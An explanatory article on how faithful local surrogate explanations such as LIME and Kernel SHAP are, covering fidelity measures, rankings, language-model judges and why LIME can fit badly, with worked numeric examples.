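# How faithful local surrogate explanations are, and whether several simple proxies together can explain rankings and language model verdicts

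## What is a local surrogate explanation, and how does LIME build one?

A local surrogate explanation uses a much simpler model to explain one output of a complex machine-learning model. The simple model imitates the complex one on inputs close to the one that produced that output, and people read the simple model instead of the complex one. The technique belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to the people who use or audit them. The best-known version is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain the predictions of any classifier.

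Suppose a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative gives the review "Friendly but slow" a 0.40 probability of being positive, and so labels it negative. If the classifier added up one fixed score per word, the restaurant's owner could explain the result by looking up three scores. Many classifiers are far more complex. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) puts BERT, a language model from 2018, at roughly 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and calls that small compared with its successors. If a model of that size produced the 0.40, nobody could find the reason just by reading its parameters.

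Researchers call a model a black box when they use only its inputs and outputs. For example, they might send it a text and record the number it returns. Often they have no choice, because the model's owner offers it only through an interface. But a method that needs only inputs and outputs can be applied unchanged to models of any design.

A surrogate, or proxy, is a simple, readable model fitted or chosen to imitate the black-box model. It might be a short list of words with a weight for each, or a small decision tree. It learns from the black-box model's outputs, right or wrong, rather than from the reviews' true labels. If the classifier misclassifies a review, a good surrogate makes the same mistake. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's, and a surrogate without it does not explain that model.

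Surrogates can be global or local. A global surrogate has to imitate the black-box model on all inputs, or nearly all. Singh and Anand (2016) tried this for web search in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*. They trained a complex ranker on 5,000 queries, used it to rank the results of further queries, and then trained a second ranker, built from decision trees, on those rankings. One version of the second ranker used only 24 features, all easy for a person to understand, such as whether the query words occur in the document. It matched the complex ranker only loosely. This is the usual problem with global surrogates, because a model simple enough to understand is often too simple to match a complex one on all inputs.

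A local surrogate has to match the black-box model only near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) show the benefit of this on toy data in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. They took a neural network that separates two classes of points in a plane, picked one point, drew circles of different sizes around it, and fitted a linear classifier to 2,000 sample points from each circle. As the circle shrank, the linear classifier matched the network more closely, until the gains levelled off. The weight of the first feature also changed sign, from positive in the widest circle to negative in the smaller ones. A feature can therefore have one effect on the prediction over the whole range of inputs and the opposite effect near the input being explained.

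A surrogate that holds only for a very small region around one review may be accurate and readable but nearly useless, since it can't be used to predict what would happen to a slightly different review. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of the region coverage, and would choose the surrogate with more coverage when fidelity and simplicity are equal.

### How LIME works

LIME first describes the input in terms that a person can follow. For a text, these are its distinct words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if absent. For an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, which LIME can leave as they are or grey out. The black-box model may use a different representation, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words, but the explanation refers only to the presence or absence of parts that the reader can see.

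LIME next makes perturbations, which are altered copies of the input. Mardaoui and Garreau describe how the standard software does this for text. If the text has d distinct words, LIME draws a number s at random between 1 and d, picks s of the words at random, and deletes every occurrence of each. By default, it repeats this 5,000 times.

LIME then sends every perturbation to the black-box model and records the output. The output must be a number, so for a classifier LIME normally uses the probability of one class rather than the predicted label. This step takes most of the computing time. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees, here 1,000) with 5,000 samples, and about ten minutes for a prediction of Inception, a large image classifier from Google.

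LIME gives more weight to perturbed copies that are more similar to the original review, so a copy missing one word counts more than a copy with only one word left. This weighting makes the surrogate local, because the random deletions can remove any number of words, including all of them.

Last, LIME fits a linear model to the weighted samples. The model's output for any perturbation is a starting value plus one weight for each word still present. To keep the explanation short, the user sets a maximum number of words, K. The original method picks the K words with the lasso, a form of regression that forces weak weights to exactly zero, and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares. The user sees these words and their weights. Each weight is an attribution, a number that measures how much that part of the input moved the output.

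Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input to be explained and f is the black-box model. G is the family of models simple enough to consider, for instance all linear models, and g is any one member of it. "Argmin" means that LIME looks for the g that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible, and ξ(x), the explanation, is that g. The expression has two parts. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

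L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · ( f(z) − g(z′) )²

The sum runs over all perturbations. For each one, the black-box model receives the altered text z, and the surrogate receives z′, the row of ones and zeros that represents it. The difference between their outputs is the surrogate's error on that perturbation. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is larger for perturbations closer to the original, where D is the distance between the two and the width σ sets how fast the weight falls as that distance grows.

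The second part, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. For a decision tree, it could be the depth. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and to infinity if it uses more. Without such a penalty, the surrogate that best imitates the model would usually be the one with the most words, and a reader would not learn much from 300 weights.

### A worked example

The three-word review has only eight possible versions, so the calculation fits in a table. The black-box outputs below are invented. The weights follow the formula that Mardaoui and Garreau derive for text, in which closeness depends only on the share of words deleted, s/d: exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²), with the default width ν = 0.25. To keep the arithmetic short, each version counts once, including the original, whereas LIME would draw thousands of samples and repeat the same versions many times.

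| Text sent to the classifier | Words deleted | Black-box output | Weight | Surrogate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly but slow | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Friendly but | 1 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Friendly slow | 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| but slow | 1 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Friendly | 2 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| but | 2 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| slow | 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| (empty text) | 3 | 0.50 | 0.0003 | 0.58 |

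Weighted least squares on these eight rows gives a starting value of 0.58 and attributions of +0.31 for "friendly", −0.09 for "but" and −0.40 for "slow". For the full review, these add up to 0.58 + 0.31 − 0.09 − 0.40 = 0.40. This suggests to the owner that "slow" lowers the classifier's score more than "friendly" raises it, and that "but" lowers it slightly.

The surrogate's largest error is on the empty text, where it outputs 0.58 and the classifier outputs 0.50. This adds almost nothing to the weighted error, because the empty text has a weight of 0.0003.

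If the user asks for at most two words, LIME drops "but" and refits, and the surrogate becomes 0.495 + 0.330 for "friendly" − 0.382 for "slow". For the full review it gives 0.443, while the classifier gives 0.40. The shorter list makes the surrogate less accurate by about 0.04, which hardly matters for this review because both numbers mean "negative".

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's weights are meaningful in some simple cases. With enough samples, the weights settle around fixed values, so two runs of LIME on the same review should roughly agree. If the black-box model is linear, the weight LIME gives a word is approximately the word's coefficient in the model times its TF-IDF value, a score that is high when a word is frequent in this text and rare in others. For simple decision trees, the words that determine the tree's decision get large weights. These proofs leave out the step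 that cuts the list down to K words. They also cover only models that a person could interpret without LIME, which excludes neural networks.

People can use such weights to spot a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's explanation for one message rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned patterns produced by the mailing system, and its accuracy was 57.3% on separately collected web pages about the same two subjects.

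In a second test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw which patches of the image LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The group was small, and the researchers had planted a flaw that is easy to see when a patch of snow is highlighted.

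### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP replaces LIME's sample weights, which are chosen by judgement, with weights derived from a theorem. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each adds to every possible coalition. Treating words as the players and the black-box output as the payoff, they prove that a linear regression like LIME's yields exactly the Shapley values, provided that it drops the complexity penalty and weights a version with k of M words present by (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from M. This weight is the same for a text with one word missing as for a text with one word left, whereas LIME would give those two versions of a 15-word text weights of about 0.99 and 0.01. The formula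 gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty text, which the software handles by forcing the surrogate to match the black-box model exactly on both, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods. The attributions therefore always add up to the actual output, which LIME does not guarantee. If absent words are again represented by deletion, the eight outputs in the table give +0.34 for "friendly", −0.06 for "but" and −0.38 for "slow", which, added to the empty text's 0.50, make exactly 0.40. The two methods nearly agree on this review, but they can differ when words interact. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice of weighting significantly changes how such non-linear effects are divided among the features.

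### Outputs that combine many decisions

The review classifier makes one decision about one text, but a search engine returns a ranked list, which in effect contains a decision about every pair of documents. If document A ranks above document B, the engine has in effect decided that A suits the query better. A ranking of n documents contains n(n − 1)/2 of these decisions, because each document is paired with n − 1 others and each pair counts once. That makes 45 decisions for ten documents and 4,950 for a hundred.

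Singh and Anand (2018), in *Interpreting search result rankings through intent modeling*, treat a ranking as an aggregation of many decisions and argue that this makes it hard to apply explanation methods built for simpler tasks. The meaning of "local" also changes slightly, since for a ranker it refers to one query and the list it returns, rather than one text and its altered copies, as it did for the classifier. Lyu and Anand (2023), in *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers*, write the list as a set of preferences of the form "this document above that one", so explaining a ranking means explaining all or most of its pairs.

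Researchers have run LIME on each document in turn, with the engine's relevance score as the output, to explain why that document scored as it did. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) calls such explanations pointwise. It distinguishes them from pairwise explanations, which concern why one document ranks above another, and listwise explanations, which try to cover the whole top of the list with a single account. Combining pointwise explanations does not produce a listwise one. A hundred documents would have a hundred separate word lists, and the word "keyboard" might raise the score of every document that contains it without determining the order of any two of them.

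Small errors also matter more in a ranking than in a single verdict. The two-word surrogate for the restaurant review was off by about 0.04, which didn't change the verdict. But if two documents have relevance scores of 0.80 and 0.77, a surrogate that scores the first 0.04 too low and the second correctly will reverse their order. Long lists contain many such close pairs, so a surrogate can approximate the scores well and still put many pairs in the wrong order.

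Singh and Anand distinguish rankers that give out a relevance score for any query and document from the stricter case of rankers that give out only the order. LIME as described above needs a number for every perturbation, so it has nothing to fit in the stricter case. A surrogate for such a ranker has to predict which document in a pair ranks higher. The usual choice is a second ranker that orders the documents by a formula a person can read, such as counting how often the query words occur.

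Language models that grade other language models raise the same problem. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) studied using a strong model such as GPT-4 to judge chatbot answers. In one set-up, the judge scores a single answer, much as a ranker scores a document. In another, it sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The second set-up produces pairwise decisions directly, and Zheng and colleagues note that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, so judging each pair once on all 80 questions of MT-bench, their test set, takes 1,200 verdicts. As a precaution, they show each pair in both orders and count a win only when the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of calls to the judge.

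Evaluators then combine the verdicts into a win rate for each chatbot and rank the chatbots by win rate on a leaderboard. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for six models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It compares the win rates from a judge's verdicts with those from human votes on the same pairs, and finds that a judge's raw verdicts can put the models in a different order. Explaining why one chatbot finished above another means explaining hundreds of verdicts on different questions. Those verdicts may not be consistent with any ranking, since a judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

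## How is fidelity measured, and what score counts as good?

Measuring fidelity means giving the surrogate and the black-box model the same inputs and comparing their outputs. The formula for the comparison depends on whether the black-box model returns a score, a class, a set of probabilities or a ranking.

### Scores

LIME already computes one measure of fidelity when it fits the surrogate, the weighted squared error L. For the three-word restaurant review, L is 0.00037, the weighted sum of the squared differences between the two models' outputs before rounding. It is hard to say whether that is good, because the sum grows with the number of perturbations and would be 10,000 times larger if the classifier reported percentages instead of fractions.

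R² avoids both problems by dividing the surrogate's error by the variation in the black-box model's own output:

R² = 1 − [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)² ]

The symbols mean the same as in LIME's formula, and f̄ is the weighted average of the black-box outputs, which is 0.46 for the review. The sum in the denominator is 0.262, so R² is 1 − 0.00037/0.262 = 0.999, and the surrogate accounts for 99.9% of the variation. If all eight versions are weighted equally, the poor match on the empty text matters more and R² falls to 0.986.

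Scores on real models are often much lower. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME to explain a random forest that classifies wines. For the two wines they plotted, R² never rose above 0.6 at any neighbourhood width they tried.

R² can also be low when the surrogate is never far off. Suppose a classifier returns 0.90 for half of the perturbations and 0.92 for the other half. A surrogate that always outputs 0.91 is wrong by only 0.01 each time, yet its R² is zero because it accounts for none of the small variation in the outputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) uses the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference, which is in the units of the output and would be 0.01 here. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, divide each difference by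 the larger of the two outputs, average the results and subtract the average from one. This gives the same difference more weight when the outputs are small. Overshooting by 0.03 counts as an error of about 17% when the black-box output is 0.15 and about 3% when it is 0.90.

### Classes and probabilities

For a classifier, the simplest measure is label agreement, the share of inputs to which both models give the same class:

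label agreement = (number of inputs with the same label) / (number of inputs)

If an output of 0.50 or more counts as positive, the review's surrogate disagrees with the classifier on "Friendly slow" and "but". The classifier returns 0.50 for both, and the surrogate returns 0.49. Label agreement is therefore 6/8 = 0.75, even though the surrogate's R² is 0.999.

Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* that a surrogate should nevertheless match the classifier's labels rather than its probabilities. Someone refused a mortgage wants to know what would have changed the bank's decision, and may not care what would have moved an estimated probability of default from 0.62 to 0.61. They add that classifiers' probabilities are often unreliable, since developers usually optimize for correct labels. But label agreement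 ignores changes that don't cross the threshold. If deleting a word lowers the classifier's output from 0.40 to 0.10, a surrogate that predicts no change still gets a perfect score.

The squared Hellinger distance compares whole sets of class probabilities. If the black-box model gives class c the probability p_c and the surrogate gives it q_c, the distance is

H² = ½ · Σ (√p_c − √q_c)²

with the sum running over the classes. It is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no class in common. The two-word surrogate for the review gave the positive class about 0.44 where the classifier gave 0.40, and the distance between them is 0.0008. If the surrogate had said 0.00 where the classifier said 0.04, the gap would have been the same size but the distance about 0.020, some 25 times larger. The measure thus treats the difference between "unlikely" and "impossible" as a serious error.

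In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) define fidelity as the average of this distance over all items, so a lower fidelity is better. They call this somewhat paradoxical.

### Rankings

Suppose a search engine ranks four documents A, B, C, D, and the surrogate ranks them A, C, B, D. There are six pairs, and the surrogate reverses only B and C. Pair agreement is 5/6 = 0.83. Kendall's tau subtracts the disagreeing pairs before dividing:

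τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2) = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67

Without ties, tau is twice the pair agreement minus one, so the two measures give the same information on different scales. A tau of 0.5 means that the surrogate orders three in four pairs correctly. Ordering pairs by coin toss would give a tau of 0 on average.

This link does not hold when there are ties. A surrogate that counts query words might score B and C equally because they contain the same number. The pair then counts as neither an agreement nor a disagreement, so tau rises to 5/6 = 0.83 while pair agreement stays at 0.83.

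### What a surrogate scores by ignoring the input

Suppose the classifier labels 95 of 100 perturbed reviews positive. A surrogate that always outputs 0.95 agrees with 95 of the 100 labels. But if the labels are written as 1 and 0, their average is 0.95, so the surrogate's R² is zero, because R² measures improvement over always predicting the average. Gaudel and colleagues point out that R² can also be negative, which means the surrogate does worse than the best constant.

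| Measure | Perfect surrogate | Surrogate that ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted squared error | 0 | The weighted variation of the outputs (0.262 for the review) |
| R² | 1 | 0, for the best constant |
| Label agreement | 1 | The share of the most common label |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0 | Depends on how much the probabilities vary |
| Pair agreement | 1 | 0.5 on average, for a random order |
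| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0 on average, for a random order |

This comparison matters most for label agreement, because its baseline changes from one sample to the next. Vlassopoulos and colleagues therefore report how their samples divide between the classes. In a test on computer-drawn flowers, their surrogate matched 97.0% of the classifier's labels, and 50.2% of the points belonged to one class. A constant surrogate would have matched about half the labels, so 97.0% is a strong result. For unbalanced data, the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes another remedy, which is to compute fidelity separately for each class. The constant surrogate for the 100 reviews would then score 100% on the positive ones and 0% on the negative ones.

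Short rankings have a different problem, because a random order often scores well. Four documents have 24 possible orders, and four of those get at least five of the six pairs right, so one random ranking in six would match or beat the tau of 0.67 above. With ten documents, only about one random order in 430 reaches a tau of 0.67. A high tau on a single short list is therefore weak evidence, and a high average over many queries is much stronger.

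Beating a constant or a random order is still a low bar. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) compared surrogates fitted to neural networks that predict numbers with linear models trained directly on the data. In several cases, surrogates with a high R² to the network predicted the real outcomes worse than the linear models did. A surrogate can account for most of the variation in a network's predictions but miss the part that makes the network better than a linear model, so even a high R² may not be enough for a user who wants to know what the network adds.

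### The inputs behind the number

The same surrogate can have many fidelity scores, depending on where someone tests it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* makes the choice explicit in its account of a measure called infidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it as

INFD = E[ ( φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

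where I is a perturbation, φ·I is the change in output that the attributions φ predict for it, and E is the average over a stated distribution of perturbations. Take the restaurant review again. Deleting "friendly" and "but" together should lower the output by 0.31 − 0.09 = 0.22, and it actually lowers it by 0.25, so the squared gap is 0.0009. The average squared gap is several times larger over the review's two-word deletions than over its one-word deletions. The attributions are the same in both cases.

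Vlassopoulos and colleagues conclude that no single measure of fidelity can compare methods that draw their samples from different regions. They score their own surrogate by label agreement on its own sample, and a variant of LIME by R² on LIME's sample. The scores are 97.0% and 21.7% respectively on the flowers, and 97.3% and 32.7% on photographs of celebrities. The two methods' scores can't be compared directly because they use different formulas on different points. On the celebrity photographs, the methods were about equally good at finding a nearby image that the classifier would label differently. Vlassopoulos and colleagues suggest that the LIME variant may have located the boundary between the classes quite well while matching the probabilities badly.

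The width of the test region also affects the fidelity score. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) fit a surrogate, draw a sphere around the input, and score the surrogate on new points from inside the sphere. On two interlocking crescents of points, LIME's surrogates scored significantly worse in small spheres than in large ones, so a researcher who tested only in large spheres would have called them faithful. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a method for auditing explanations of medical images, compares two distance measures for weighting the samples and finds that the choice can also influence fidelity.

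Testing on new points also guards against overfitting, which happens when a model fits accidents of its sample. Ribeiro and colleagues propose estimating LIME's faithfulness on the same perturbations used to fit it, which takes little computation but overstates faithfulness. *LAMP* (2025), a study of linear surrogates for language models, notes that R² on the fitting sample can never fall when a linear surrogate gains another feature, even if that feature is a useless word. Seppäläinen and colleagues found a large effect of this kind on Adult, a standard dataset of personal records. Hundreds of local surrogates matched the black-box model better than a single linear model did on the items used to build them, but the single linear model had the smaller average error on unseen items, although it came within the set tolerance for only about 60% of the data points.

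For rankings, a fair test must keep related pairs together. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* (2021) splits document pairs into ten parts, fits the surrogate on nine and tests it on the tenth, rotating which part is held out. Each pair appears in the data twice, as "A against B" and "B against A", so both copies always go into the same part. Otherwise, the surrogate could score well by reversing answers it has already seen.

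Some evaluators might also drop near-ties. Suppose the engine gave the four documents scores of 0.90, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.20. Leaving out pairs less than 0.02 apart removes B and C, the only pair the surrogate got wrong, and pair agreement rises from 0.83 to 1.00. This is defensible because the engine prefers B so slightly that the order of B and C hardly needs an explanation. But the rule removes the pairs on which surrogates are most likely to fail, and it can't be used on a ranker that outputs only an order. Evaluators who drop near-ties should report how many pairs they left out.

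Finally, the score depends on how much of the list counts. Singh and Anand report tau for the top ten separately, because users care most about the first results. A thousand documents make 499,500 pairs, and only 45 of them are within the top ten, so a surrogate could scramble the top ten with almost no effect on the tau for the whole list. *RankingSHAP* (2024) suggests counting only pairs that contain a top document. In the four-document example, five pairs contain at least one of the top two documents, A and B, and the surrogate orders four of those pairs correctly, for an agreement of 0.80. If both documents must be in the top two, only the pair A and B remains, and agreement is 1.00.

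The choice of documents on which tau is measured can reverse the ranking of two surrogates. Singh and Anand imitated a search engine that adds ten words to each query, using a simple ranker with up to ten added words of its own. When they chose those words to fit only the 45 document pairs in the top ten, tau was 0.96 for the top ten and 0.32 for the top thousand. When they also used randomly drawn pairs, about 2,500 in all, tau was 0.50 for the top ten and 0.78 for the top thousand. They treat the 0.96 as a sign of overfitting, since the engine had added few of the chosen words. For an engine that took its extra words from a different source, however, fitting to the top ten gave a tau of only 0.31 there.

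A compromise is to sample the top more heavily. *Towards Axiomatic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* uses all 190 pairs from the top 20 documents and 1% of the other pairs in the top thousand. The top pairs then make up nearly 4% of the sample, about a hundred times their share of all pairs. *Rank-LIME* (2022), which adapts LIME to ranked lists, reports both tau and a score that gives more weight to high-scoring documents. Its lead over other methods was larger on the weighted score, which suggests that it is especially good at the top of the list. The explanation methods tested in the paper had 29.7% higher fidelity for BM25, a classic formula based on word counts, than for a ranker built on BERT. A score that is good for a surrogate of BERT might therefore be poor for a surrogate of BM25.

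### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Making a surrogate more complex can raise its fidelity. For the review, R² is 0.975 with two words and 0.999 with three. Keeping only six of the 200 distinct words in a real review could lower fidelity far more. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a trade-off among complexity, fidelity and coverage, which is the size of the region where the surrogate has to hold. A user can fix any two and see how good the third can get. For example, a doctor might require at most five factors and 95% label agreement, then ask how different another patient can be before the explanation stops working.

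In a toy example that was not restricted to a local region, a decision tree with five levels and seven end points matched 92% of a black-box model's labels. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that a tree of the same size could do at least as well on a smaller region, or that a smaller tree could reach the same 92%. They tested the idea on a neural network trained on points arranged in circles. Trees of unlimited depth matched the network well and needed fewer branches as the region shrank.

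They found a similar pattern in a diabetes dataset, where they fitted linear classifiers with a lasso penalty of varying strength. As the regions shrank, accuracy at a given penalty generally rose and the surrogates began to use fewer features. To see how much chance contributed, they returned to the crescents and fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. Small regions still had an advantage on average, and the surrogates differed slightly more from one another as the radius grew.

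These results differ from those of Laugel and colleagues, whose LIME surrogates did worse in small regions, because the surrogates were fitted differently. Poyiadzi and colleagues drew new points from each region and fitted a new surrogate to them, while Laugel and colleagues kept the surrogate fixed and shrank only the region in which they tested it. Shrinking the region helps if the surrogate gets enough informative points from inside it. LIME usually narrows the neighbourhood by reducing the weight of distant samples, which does not guarantee enough such points. When Gaudel and colleagues used a very narrow setting on the wine data, almost all the sample weight fell on the original wine, and LIME gave every feature a coefficient of zero.

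### Instability

Users often apply an explanation to cases slightly different from the one it was made for. Instability measures how badly that goes. Seppäläinen and colleagues take the surrogate gᵢ made for item i, apply it to the item's κ nearest neighbours in the data, and average the loss ℓ, which is the squared error for scores and the squared Hellinger distance for class probabilities:

instability = (1/nκ) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ( gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ) )

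The outer sum runs over all n items and the inner sum over each item's neighbours; they use five. Suppose a surrogate is off by 0.02 on its own review and by 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 on five similar reviews. Its squared error is 0.0004 on its own review and averages 0.013 on the neighbours, more than 30 times as large. The owner could trust it for the original review but should be careful about using it to predict the next review's score.

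Other papers use similar words for different properties. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses "stability" to mean robustness to randomness, such as whether two runs on the same input give similar explanations, and "regularity" to mean whether similar inputs get similar explanations. A surrogate can do well on both and still have high instability. For example, a method that returned the same three weights for every review would be perfectly stable and regular, but its errors could be large everywhere.

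## Why can a LIME explanation fit badly even for one prediction?

The surrogate for "Friendly but slow" reached an R² of 0.999 because the invented classifier's output is close to a sum of separate effects, one for each word, and a linear surrogate can only represent such sums. If the effect of one word depends on whether another is present, the surrogate will be wrong no matter how many samples LIME draws.

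### Words that act together

Two invented classifiers detect complaints, returning 1 for a complaint and 0 otherwise. The first returns 1 only if "not" and "good" are both present. The second returns 1 if exactly one of "not" and "bad" is present, so "bad" counts as a complaint and "not bad" does not. If the perturbations keep each word independently half the time and all samples count equally, the four combinations of each classifier's two words are equally common.

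| Words present | "Both present" | Its best linear surrogate | "Exactly one present" | Its best linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |

Because the words are independent, each word's least-squares attribution is the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "both present", that is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The starting value is −0.25, which makes the surrogate's average output equal the classifier's average of 0.25. The surrogate is off by 0.25 on every row, so its mean squared error is 1/16. The variance of the classifier's output is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16, so R² is 1 − (1/16)/(3/16) = 2/3.

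For "exactly one present", the average output is 0.5 whether the first word is present or absent, and the same holds for the second word. Both attributions are therefore zero, and the best surrogate always outputs 0.5. Its mean squared error is 1/4, the same as the variance of the output, so R² is 0. A user would conclude that neither word matters, although the two words completely determine the output.

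Adding a product term raises R² to 1 for both surrogates. Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when the first and second words are present and 0 when they are absent. Then "both present" equals z₁z₂, and "exactly one present" equals z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂. But a review with 30 distinct words has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and an explanation with even a small share of those terms would be hard to read.

The same failure follows from the theory of LIME for text. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each. They also derive the attributions for a model that returns 1 when all words of a given set are present. For a set of two words in a long text, with all samples weighted almost equally, their formula gives each word about 0.5. A model that returns 1 when exactly one of the two words is present equals the sum of the two single-word models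 minus twice the two-word model, so each word's attribution is about 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. This model is a simple decision tree, so LIME can't give large weights to the words that determine the decision in every tree. In Mardaoui and Garreau's main example of a tree, every word pushes the output in the same direction.

The fit improves when the perturbations stay closer to the original text. If they keep each word 90% of the time, R² rises to 0.95 for "both present" and 0.78 for "exactly one present". For "exactly one present", each word now has an attribution of −0.8, which reasonably explains "not bad", since deleting either word turns it into a complaint. If the perturbations keep each word only 10% of the time, the attributions are +0.8.

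### Kernel width and sampling noise

Researchers call LIME's weighting formula its kernel. The user can change the kernel's width, and this can affect the explanation even when the black-box model is linear.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved this for a version of LIME that explains predictions for rows of a table, such as a loan applicant's age and income. This version divides the range of each column into bins, four by default. It then draws new rows at random and fits the surrogate using only whether each new value falls in the same bin as the original. The proof assumes that the black-box model is linear, that the new rows follow a normal distribution and that the fit has no complexity penalty.

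Under these assumptions, the attributions settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows. Each value is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, so a feature that the model doesn't use gets an attribution of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight further features that had no effect. Over 20 runs with 10,000 samples each, LIME identified the two features that matter. These features affect the output equally strongly, but their theoretical attributions are 11.4 and −4.1. Reducing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature's attribution vanish.

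This can happen because of the bins. In this set-up, a feature's attribution is the weighted average output for samples inside the original's bin minus the weighted average for samples outside it. Some outside samples have higher values of the feature and some have lower values. At certain bin widths they balance exactly, so the two averages are equal and the attribution is zero. A user who chose such a width would see no sign that the feature matters.

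The surrogate can also be wrong about the row it explains. It gives the same output for every row in the same bins, so its output for the original is close to the model's output for an average row from those bins. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that this error generally does not shrink to zero as samples are added. Their follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the default software. It confirms the good result for linear models but finds potentially misleading artifacts for models that divide the input space into regions, as decision trees do.

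For text, the number of samples that Mardaoui and Garreau need for their proof grows very quickly. Leaving out numerical constants, it is

n ≳ max{ M² d⁹ e^(10/ν²), M d⁵ e^(5/ν²) } · log(8d/η) / ε²

where d is the number of distinct words, ν is the kernel width and M is a bound on the size of the model's output. With that many samples, the attributions are within ε of their fixed values with probability at least 1 − η. For 29 words and the default width of 0.25, the formula asks for more than 10⁸⁰ samples.

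This number is sufficient but far from necessary. For small decision trees and reviews of about 30 distinct words, the attributions from 100 runs with the default 5,000 samples clustered around the predicted values. They clustered more tightly with 8,000 samples and varied wildly with 50. A narrower kernel seemed to spread them out, as the formula suggests.

The width also affects explanations of text. In one example, the attribution of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. But for one small decision tree, the attributions had the same order at widths of 0.05 and 0.35. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

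Repeated runs differ because each draws different perturbations, and for images the differences can be severe. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME twice on one image, with 16,384 samples each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items in both) below 0.4. For comparison, two lists of ten image patches with five in common would score 0.33. R² on this image was close to zero.

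Tan and colleagues trace the problem to tiny sample weights. Image LIME keeps or replaces each patch with equal probability, so a typical sample of an image with 20 patches has about ten replaced. With their weighting formula at a width of 0.25, a sample with one patch replaced has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with ten replaced has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two samples in 100,000 have at most one patch replaced, so most runs of 16,384 samples contain none. The fit also penalizes large attributions, and when the samples have almost no weight, this penalty dominates and pushes every attribution towards zero. The small differences that remain depend on the few samples that happened to be closest to the original image.

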